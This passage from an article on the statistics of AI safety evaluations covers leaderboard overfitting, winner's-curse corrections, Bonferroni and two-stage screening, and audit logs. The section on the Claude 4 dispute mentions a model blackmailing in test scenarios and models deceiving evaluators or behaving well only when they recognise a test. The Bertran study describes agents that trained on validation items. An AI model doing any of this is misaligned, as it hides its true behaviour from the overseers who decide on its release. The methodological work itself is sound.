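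Their main theorem gives the number of test items needed at a fixed accuracy and confidence. For any fixed number of criteria d, this number grows only with log k, as it would without adaptive submissions. Once d reaches a constant multiple of log k, it grows with √k, the same as for general adaptive questions. The proof encodes an arbitrary question in a submission. The analyst chooses a model certain to be best under a particular weighting and shifts its error rates slightly, by an amount that depends on the answer to the question. The leaderboard has to report the new best value, which reveals the answer. The required number of items stays on the order of √k even if the leaderboard shows only an approximate winner, because the analyst can find the answer by repeated comparisons.

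Allouah and Duchi also propose a remedy, the Frontier Ladder, which releases a noisy set of scores only when a model improves on the earlier ones by a clear margin under some weighting. A simpler approach is to let users rank models on only one criterion at a time. The number of clear improvements then grows in proportion to d, and the penalty for adaptivity reaches the √k scale only when d is about as large as k. An evaluator could report the five categories of Menu A through five separate Ladders and refuse to publish arbitrary combinations. The theorem doesn't settle whether the penalty is already large with five categories and 20 checkpoints, because it leaves the constants unspecified and concerns the worst case.

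### An attack on real benchmark data

To see whether the problem occurs at realistic sizes, Allouah and Duchi simulated attacks using stored results from four language model benchmarks. They divided each benchmark into a calibration set, a reused set that produced the feedback and a held-out set used only at the end. On the calibration set, they picked two models that tended to fail on different questions. The attacker then submitted thousands of random routers, each with a fixed random rule for sending every question to one of the two models. The attacker kept the routers that looked good in the feedback and combined them by majority vote into a final router. Only this last submission depended on earlier feedback.

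They compared two kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback revealed a router's overall score only if it set a new record. Pareto feedback revealed the router's score on every criterion, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all criteria and better on one. The final router counted as a false winner if it ranked first among the genuine models on the reused set but not on the held-out set. The attacks used 32,768 submissions, or 2,048 on LiveBench, with 250 trials per benchmark.

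| Benchmark | Criteria | Items in reused set | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not rank first on held-out data in any trial. On HELM Capabilities under Pareto feedback, its average rank was 1.3 on the reused set and 5.7 on the held-out set. Much of the difference between Pareto and scalar feedback comes from how many scores each revealed. On HELM Capabilities, Pareto feedback revealed the scores of about 1,018 random routers per trial, while scalar feedback revealed about two. On HELM Lite, scalar feedback revealed almost none, so the attacker had nothing to combine.

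Requiring a clear margin reduced false winners, but less under Pareto feedback than under scalar feedback. With a margin of half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate was 66.8% under Pareto feedback and 8.4% under scalar feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but began to hide real improvements.

Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Their attacker aimed only to exploit the feedback and used tens of thousands of random routers, far more than 20 checkpoints. But safety teams usually see far more than Pareto feedback, including every category score for every checkpoint and the full text of the failures. The attack also needed only one adaptive step, so limiting development to a few rounds doesn't by itself prevent the problem.

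### Evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm

Older machine learning studies suggest that model rankings can survive repeated use of a test set. In work published in 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Researchers usually attribute the drops to slight differences in the new images rather than to overfitting to the old ones. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboards with final rankings on separate data for more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little substantial overfitting.

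A release decision, however, depends on the level of harm as well as the ranking. If a suite ranked 20 checkpoints correctly but understated all their harmful-response rates by several points, a leaderboard would be unaffected, but a developer could release an unacceptable model.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) examined why reuse usually does so little harm, using research agents based on Claude Opus. An agent developed models for eight tasks, from census data to language modelling, and received a validation score after each attempt. Another agent summarised each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens (word fragments). A fresh agent with the training data but no access to the validation set then tried to reproduce the result from that summary. It came within 5% of the original result or beat it for 38 of 41 improvements. A strategy that fits into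 such a short message can't contain much information about the particular validation items.

In a second experiment, the agent learned only whether each attempt had beaten its previous best, a one-bit version of the Ladder. On all eight tasks, it did at least as well on held-out data as with full scores. In the counting argument for this version, 50 attempts allow about 14 million possible histories before the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation items, a union bound over them widens the margin of error only from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, where the actual gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

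The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation items themselves and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one, often because the agent had trained on validation items. Fresh agents working from 128-token summaries failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, and also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. Safety developers who read a checkpoint's failures and write training data to fix them have the same kind of access as these agents, though not the same instructions, whereas the agents that produced the reassuring results saw only scores.

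Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured a milder kind of reuse. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks, with eight model types per benchmark. In each of 30 runs per type, they drew 30 random training settings and chose the best either on a separate validation set or on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy for all 40 combinations of model type and benchmark, by about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to 2.8 on a small language task. In 35 of the 40, the increase was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Tuning every model on the test set left the ranking unchanged on three benchmarks and swapped two closely matched neighbours on each of the other two.

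The comparison was much less reliable when only one model was tuned on the test set. That model could overtake a better competitor tuned on the validation set, and 18 of the 40 models changed rank in this way. In the running example, the developers accepted the baseline before using the suite to guide training, so only the later checkpoints benefit from tuning on it. This makes the comparison more likely to miss a decline in safety. Fregonara and colleagues also point out that random search evaluates each setting independently, and that methods learning from earlier results could overfit more.

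### Correcting the winner's score

If developers only select among finished checkpoints and do not train on the results, splitting the prompts corrects the winner's curse. In the original example, they could choose the best checkpoint on 200 prompts and measure it on the other 200. The second measurement averages 8%, the correct value, but its standard error rises to 1.9 points. Repeating this with many random splits and averaging the results makes the estimate depend less on any one split.

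*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for people who try many prompts or programs with the same language model and report the best. Its method, SIREN, begins when the search has ended and the shortlist is fixed. It takes questions that the search did not use and splits them in half ten times. In each split, one half sets each candidate's weight, and the other provides the scores for a weighted average. The confidence interval accounts for both the noise in the scores and the effect of each question on the weights.

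The tests of SIREN used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, 11 open models and two search methods. Reporting the highest score on the evaluation questions overstated performance by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, compared with the reference value for SIREN's selection rule. This could reverse the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. On law questions with random search, the highest score gave the right answer in 15 of 44 cases and SIREN in 42. With the other search method, both were right in 40 of 44.

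These figures probably exaggerate the winner's curse, because SIREN weights the shortlisted candidates almost equally. With the settings in the main experiments, a candidate that scores five percentage points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a developer who deploys only the best candidate should expect to do somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap reflects different targets, and they separately compare each method with its own target. They use near-equal weights because their theory requires the weights to change smoothly. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, giving the best one all the weight, as a developer who releases a single checkpoint has to do, reduced the coverage of their nominal 95% intervals to 89.8%.

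The overstatement also has an upper limit if the checkpoints do not depend on the prompts. Allouah and Duchi prove that for t models, the best score on n items overstates performance by at most √(ln(2t)/(2n)) on average, regardless of how the models' errors are related. For 20 checkpoints and 400 prompts, that is 6.8 points, well above the 2.5 points in the example. No such limit applies once developers have trained on the prompts. Splitting the suite doesn't help then either, because both halves guided the training. SIREN avoids this problem only because its evaluation questions are separate from those used in the search.

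### The dispute over Claude 4

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that included, for the first time, a detailed alignment assessment. The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist objected that Anthropic seemed to run the same evaluations on many snapshots, use the results to guide training, and stop when a snapshot passed enough of them. Such a process guarantees that the released model passes, whether or not it is aligned. The model could be deceiving the evaluators, could have learned to behave well only in situations like the tested ones, or could be the first snapshot to pass by luck. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early snapshot and advised against deploying it, but had not tested the released model. nostalgebraist wanted evaluations that played no part in development and ran only on the final model.

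Co-authors on the assessment replied that this misdescribed their work. One said they had relied mainly on searching for new inputs that made the model misbehave, not on fixed sets of prompts, and that for some problems, including the model's willingness to blackmail people in test scenarios, they had deliberately not trained on examples resembling the test. Another said that when training had drawn heavily on one evaluation, they gave more weight to others. That co-author granted that they had not strictly separated training from testing and had not held back any evaluation until the end, but thought they had done enough not to be concerned. The co-authors also stressed that the assessment was not a safety case, meaning a structured argument that the model was safe to release.

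On the statistical point, nostalgebraist is right about fixed prompts. In the running example, a checkpoint with a true rate of 5% passes a single planned test about 99% of the time and one with a rate of 8% about 47% of the time, so a pass is roughly twice as likely from the safer model. If the developer tests 20 checkpoints and releases the best-looking one, a pass is almost certain at either rate and provides hardly any evidence of safety. One co-author conceded that the description was accurate for some behaviours, which the co-author considered mundane, such as refusing harmful requests after being trained to do so, the behaviour that the running example measures.

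Searching for new inputs is an improvement because developers can't train on a prompt that nobody has written yet. The same co-author accepted that this only postpones the problem. If developers keep training until their best search methods find nothing, they have fitted the model to those methods. The co-author did not think Anthropic had iterated very hard against the assessment for this release, but outside readers had no record to check this against.

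Another argument for testing many snapshots is that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development, so the results from earlier snapshots are evidence too. The example supports this, provided that someone looks at all the results. Twenty checkpoints with a true rate of 8% give about 640 harmful answers to 8,000 prompts, an average rate of 8% with a standard error of 0.3 points. The full record makes the problem obvious, even though the winning checkpoint's score doesn't show it. The argument is weaker if training changed the model a lot, and it fails if the model behaved well on every version of the test because it recognised the test.

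nostalgebraist also saw a difficulty with the proposed remedy. If the final model fails an evaluation that the developers had held back, they will presumably try to fix the model and run the evaluation again, and it then guides development like any other. But this happens slowly if the evaluator reveals very little. Suppose the evaluator keeps 400 prompts secret, tells the developers only whether a candidate passed, and allows at most five attempts. The developers can then submit a second candidate only after one failure, a third only after two, and so on. At most five candidates can ever reach the test, and none depends on the secret prompts except through the number of failures so far. An ordinary Bonferroni correction for five tests therefore covers them, however the developers respond to each failure. To show that its rate is below 8%, a candidate would need 19 or fewer harmful answers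 instead of 22. One with a true rate of 5% would pass a given attempt about 47% of the time, compared with 72% if the developers had only one attempt.

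## A complete screening procedure, with its cost in prompts

An evaluator who plans to screen 20 checkpoints on Menu A can settle most of the procedure before running the baseline on any prompts. The plan starts with the null hypothesis for each category and checkpoint, which is that the checkpoint's harmful-response rate is no higher than the baseline's across the wider pool of requests that the prompts represent. It must also define a harmful answer. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a grant programme, Anthropic likewise asks evaluators to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail. An auditor should ask for the scoring rubric, the source of the prompts and evidence that both predate the outputs.

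### The rest of the plan

The evaluator then decides what counts as one independent observation. In the running example, this is a prompt, or a whole scenario if several prompts are rewordings of one another. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents, compared six models under three prompt conditions, and 16 of the 18 planned comparisons passed a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0028. But the tests treated repeated runs of the same scenario as independent, which the study acknowledges makes the standard errors too small. With only one randomly chosen run per configuration, 13 of the 16 remained significant, though part of that loss comes from having less data.

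This mistake inflates the false-alarm rate by a larger factor when the threshold is strict. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, the correct standard error of a model's score was 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive one when questions came in clusters. If the gap between two checkpoints had a standard error 1.4 times the assumed one, a test at the 5% level would have a false-alarm rate of about 12%. A test at the 0.05% level would have a rate of about 0.9%, or 19 times the stated one. To check for this, an auditor needs a file with one row per answer, labelled by prompt, scenario and run.

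The plan also lists the menu, including every scoring rule the evaluator might fall back on. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studies how the software around a model affects its measured safety, identified and preregistered 29 analytic choices. It found that the scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent effect, and calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. There is some evidence from psychology that fixing a plan in advance changes what researchers report. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) cites a comparison of ordinary articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports, although the two groups may also have tested different kinds of hypotheses. For a safety suite, the auditor should ask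 for the dated menu, including the scores that the evaluator later dropped.

If the evaluator wants to test only one category per checkpoint, the rule that picks the category should be a program. An auditor can test a supposedly blind rule by swapping the baseline and checkpoint labels and rerunning it. If it picks a different category, it isn't blind. For a permutation test that repeats the choice, the auditor should check that the selection code runs inside the reshuffling loop.

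Finally, the plan sets the error budget, which here is a 5% chance of any false alarm across all 20 checkpoints. If the evaluator doesn't know in advance how many checkpoints there will be, they need a spending schedule instead of an equal split of the 5%. The auditor should ask when the evaluator fixed the number of checkpoints and whether anyone changed it after seeing results.

### What each threshold costs

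The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005 for all 100 tests and 0.0025 with a valid choice of one category per checkpoint. To see what the difference is worth, let p be the baseline's harmful-response rate and d the smallest rise that the test should detect 80% of the time. The number of prompts needed in each category is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(z + 0.84)²/d²,

where z is the normal cut-off for the threshold (2.81 for 0.0025 and 3.29 for 0.0005) and 0.84 is the cut-off for 80% power. The ratio of (3.29 + 0.84)² to (2.81 + 0.84)² is 1.28, so full Bonferroni needs about 28% more prompts. Dunnett's calculation for the shared baseline raises the stricter threshold to 0.0007, which would shrink the difference to about 22%.

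With 400 prompts per category and a baseline rate of 5%, the formula gives a detectable rise of 3.8 points for one uncorrected test, 5.6 points after valid selection and 6.4 points with full Bonferroni. These figures are too low because the formula assumes a 5% rate for both models, and a score becomes noisier as the rate rises. The next table corrects for this and assumes 80% power, a normal approximation and no pairing.

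| Procedure | Threshold | Detectable rise with 400 prompts | Prompts per category, 5% to 10% | Prompts per category, 5% to 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 0.05 | 4.6 points | 340 | 1,740 |
| Valid choice of one category at each of 20 checkpoints | 0.0025 | 7.2 points | 740 | 3,750 |
| All 100 tests with Bonferroni | 0.0005 | 8.4 points | 950 | 4,810 |

If pairing halves the variance, as Wang's rule of thumb suggests, the numbers of prompts fall by half too.

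The normal approximation is adequate for planning, but deciding whether to raise an alarm requires an exact test. Suppose the baseline gave 20 harmful answers out of 400 and the checkpoint gave 46. The approximate p-value is 0.0004, which is below the full Bonferroni threshold, but the exact p-value is 0.0006, which is above it, so there should be no alarm. At the two stricter thresholds in the table, an exact unpaired test requires 43 and 47 harmful answers, each one more than the approximation requires. The approximation's error grows as harmful answers become rarer. With two harmful answers from the baseline and nine from the checkpoint, the approximate p-value is 0.017 and the exact one is about 0.03.

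For very rare harms, the choice between these thresholds hardly matters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a run with no harmful answers should lower the odds that a model has a given harm rate instead of half that rate. A clean run on 520 prompts, the size of the public set AdvBench, divides the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by about 14, but divides the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% by only about 1.3. In that lower range, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean run. An evaluator worried about rare weapons answers therefore gains more from better prompts than from a better threshold. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, a red-teaming campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers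 on a fixed set when comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both models, its failure would provide no evidence of safety.

### When the selector picks the wrong category

To detect a doubled fraud rate, valid selection needs about 740 prompts in each of five categories instead of 950, which saves about 22,000 answers across the 21 models in the training run. A selector that works from pooled answers still needs all five categories. The saving is useless if the selector picks a category that hasn't changed.

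With 400 prompts per category, the chance of detecting the doubled fraud rate is 27% with full Bonferroni and 45% with a fraud test at the 0.0025 level. A selector therefore has to pick fraud about 60% of the time to match Bonferroni. With 740 prompts per category, the chances are 64% and 80%, so the selector has to pick fraud about 80% of the time.

Picking the category with the most harmful answers in the pool works much better than that when all five baseline rates are 5%. With 400 prompts, this rule picks fraud 94% of the time, and the whole procedure detects the increase about 43% of the time. But if hate speech starts at 15%, as in the earlier example, the procedure has almost no chance of detecting the increase in fraud, while Bonferroni's chance of detecting it is unchanged.

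An evaluator can reduce this risk by comparing each category's pooled total with the total expected from older models, then picking the category with the largest excess. The rule stays blind if the expected totals come from separate data. It still fails when the older models predict the new baseline poorly.

### A lenient screen and a strict confirmation

Missing a real danger can mean releasing a dangerous model, which is much worse than the retest and perhaps some delay that follow a false alarm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes standards for measuring how much a model helps people cause harm, draws the same contrast. It recommends at least 95% power for the smallest effect of concern and lenient corrections for multiple tests, because strict ones such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks". It also asks researchers to report both corrected and raw p-values.

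The evaluator can avoid most of the false alarms that leniency brings by treating each alarm from the first screen as a lead and testing it again on fresh outputs. If the two stages are independent, the chance that an unchanged category fails both is the product of their levels. Screening every category at 5% and confirming at 1% gives

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

for each test, which is the full Bonferroni threshold. By the union bound, the chance of any confirmed false alarm in 100 tests is at most 5%. If a valid selector picks one category per checkpoint, both stages can use the 5% level, because 0.05 × 0.05 is 0.0025.

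The table below compares the procedures when the fraud rate has doubled from 5% to 10% at one checkpoint and nothing else has changed. For single-stage procedures, the table gives the number of prompts per category. The two-stage procedures screen with 400 prompts per category, then have both models answer 1,000 fresh prompts for each lead. The selector is the pooled-total rule, and all five categories have the same baseline rate.

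| Procedure | Answers over the training run | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bonferroni, 400 prompts | 42,000 | 27% |
| Full Bonferroni, 950 prompts | 100,000 | 80% |
| Valid selection, 740 prompts | 78,000 | 79% |
| Screen all five categories, then confirm | 54,000 | 83% |
| Screen one selected category, then confirm | 46,000 | 80% |

Confirmation saves more answers than selection does. It cuts the number needed almost in half compared with a single Bonferroni test of similar power, because only the few leads get the large sample. Once confirmation is in place, selecting a category saves only about 8,000 more answers, but it detects slightly less and can fail completely when baseline rates differ. With five categories, it is better to screen them all.

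The two-stage procedure needs more prompts than the single-stage Bonferroni test but fewer answers. With 1,000 prompts in reserve for each category, the evaluator has to write up to 7,000, compared with 4,750 for the single-stage test. If experts have to write each prompt by hand, the extra prompts may cost more than the procedure saves on answers. A claim about the existing prompts alone requires fresh answers but no new prompts. Leads are also likely to arrive in bursts because of the shared baseline.

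The two stages are independent only if the baseline answers the confirmation prompts too. If the evaluator reuses the old prompts and the stored baseline answers, a false lead has about a 7% chance of passing confirmation at the 1% level, which raises the combined rate per test from 0.0005 to about 0.0036. The choice of prompts can also bias the result. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) warns developers that cases chosen because today's model fails them may measure that model's own weaknesses. Confirmation prompts modelled on checkpoint 12's known failures would make that checkpoint look worse than an equally safe baseline. The auditor should ask who wrote the reserve prompts, when, and whether that person had seen the flagged answers.

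A more lenient first stage detects more deteriorated checkpoints, but each further gain in detection requires more answers. Screening at 20% and confirming at 0.25% keeps the combined false-alarm rate at 0.0005 and raises the chance of detection from 83% to 90%. It also produces 15 more false leads, which take 30,000 answers to check. If a checkpoint really has deteriorated this much, the extra leniency is worthwhile when catching it would justify generating more than about 450,000 answers. If only one training run in ten contains such a checkpoint, that threshold is ten times higher. Preventing the release of a model that helps people build weapons would easily justify either number, but preventing a small rise in rude answers might not.

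The procedure misses most small increases. If the fraud rate rises from 5% to 7%, the first screen (at the 5% significance level) and the confirmation each detect the increase about a third of the time, so the procedure confirms it only about 11% of the time. An unconfirmed lead therefore doesn't rule out an increase at that checkpoint.

To claim that any increase is small, the evaluator needs a separate test against a limit fixed in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* used limits of two percentage points in either direction, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends the same kind of test for nonsignificant results. In the running example, suppose the baseline and the checkpoint each gave 20 harmful answers to 400 fraud prompts. The one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the true increase is 2.5 points, so the evaluator can't rule out a two-point rise even though the counts are identical.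 To have an 80% chance of ruling it out when the two models are equally safe, the evaluator needs about 1,470 prompts.

### Running the whole pipeline on one model

An evaluator can check a procedure by running it on two sets of outputs from the same checkpoint, with one set labelled as the baseline, so that any alarm is false. The check has to include reading the outputs, revising the rubric, dropping a faulty score and picking a category, as well as the final test. If it starts after those choices, it only shows that the final test works.

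In the recommended screen, 20 same-model comparisons with five categories each make 100 tests, which should produce about five leads if the false-alarm rate is 5% as intended. Ten or more leads would then occur about 3% of the time, compared with about 55% if hidden choices had doubled the rate to 10%. Twenty comparisons are therefore enough to detect a badly broken procedure but could easily miss a moderate flaw. They also take 80,000 answers, nearly twice as many as the actual screen. A smaller, cheaper model can supply them if its harmful-response rates and the variability of its answers are similar.

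Evaluators may be more careful when they know they are being checked. A colleague can prevent this by mixing same-model pairs with the real comparisons under neutral names, and identifying them only after the evaluator has recorded every verdict. An auditor should ask for the full list of same-model pairs, including any that the evaluator reran.

The check can also reveal problems unrelated to multiple testing. The causes of high variance between runs that Martin lists include graders that give different verdicts on identical output and files left over from an earlier trial that give an agent the answer. If the evaluator scored the baseline in June and a checkpoint in September, a change in the grader could look like a change in safety. Running the same stored answers through both versions of the grader would distinguish the two.

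But a same-model check can't test whether the prompts represent the wider pool. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, both sets of outputs are identical and the check never raises an alarm, although an unlucky draw of prompts could still cause a false alarm in the real comparison.

### What published guidance asks for

Recent guidance covers parts of this procedure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends setting thresholds for practical significance before the analysis, publishing the protocol and analysis plan with a version history, and reporting effect sizes with 95% intervals alongside p-values. Arawjo puts intervals before significance tests and applies family-wise corrections when comparing several pairs of systems at once. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for how developers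 report chemical and biological evaluations, covering what the evaluations test, how developers run them and how the results inform decisions.

*Mind the GAP* is a practical model for reporting. It states the number of planned comparisons and the correction used for them, and it labels the later analyses, which have uncorrected p-values, as exploratory. An evaluator who notices something odd about forged invoices can likewise report it as exploratory, with an uncorrected p-value, until fresh outputs confirm it.

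Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) explains that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. The value of such a claim therefore depends partly on how the developer chose those evaluations.

The other is *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), an essay by Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Batalis argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments, and asks what each one measured and what claims that supports. Batalis is mainly concerned with whether results generalise. For example, a model that can spot errors added to a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone with a failed experiment. The essay doesn't discuss multiple tests, but its first question applies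 to them. An evaluator who made 100 comparisons and published the three most striking should count all 100 as what was measured.

Readers can seldom find that number in published results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had no other party's score for comparison. The reporting framework allows for preregistration, but the cards cover only information likely to appear in published documents. Commitments made before a run, pilot runs and changes made during a run belong in separate linked records.

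The evaluator should therefore log every test, including abandoned ones, with the time, the checkpoint, the prompts, the grader version, the p-value and the reason for running it. The log should also include every interim look at the results, because a reported p-value doesn't show how many looks came before it. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, researchers who checked their data up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 had a false-alarm rate of 37.6%.

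Some outside evaluators may now be able to see such records. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it can't publish all the information relevant to its safety work and had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Suppose auditors with that access find that the evaluator tried a second grader on two categories at all 20 checkpoints. The log would then contain 140 screening tests instead of 100. If any lead from either grader could have gone to confirmation, the bound on the chance of a confirmed false alarm rises from 5% to 7%. The auditors can restore it to 5% by lowering the confirmation level from 1% to about 0.7% and checking whether each confirmed alarm still passes at the new level.
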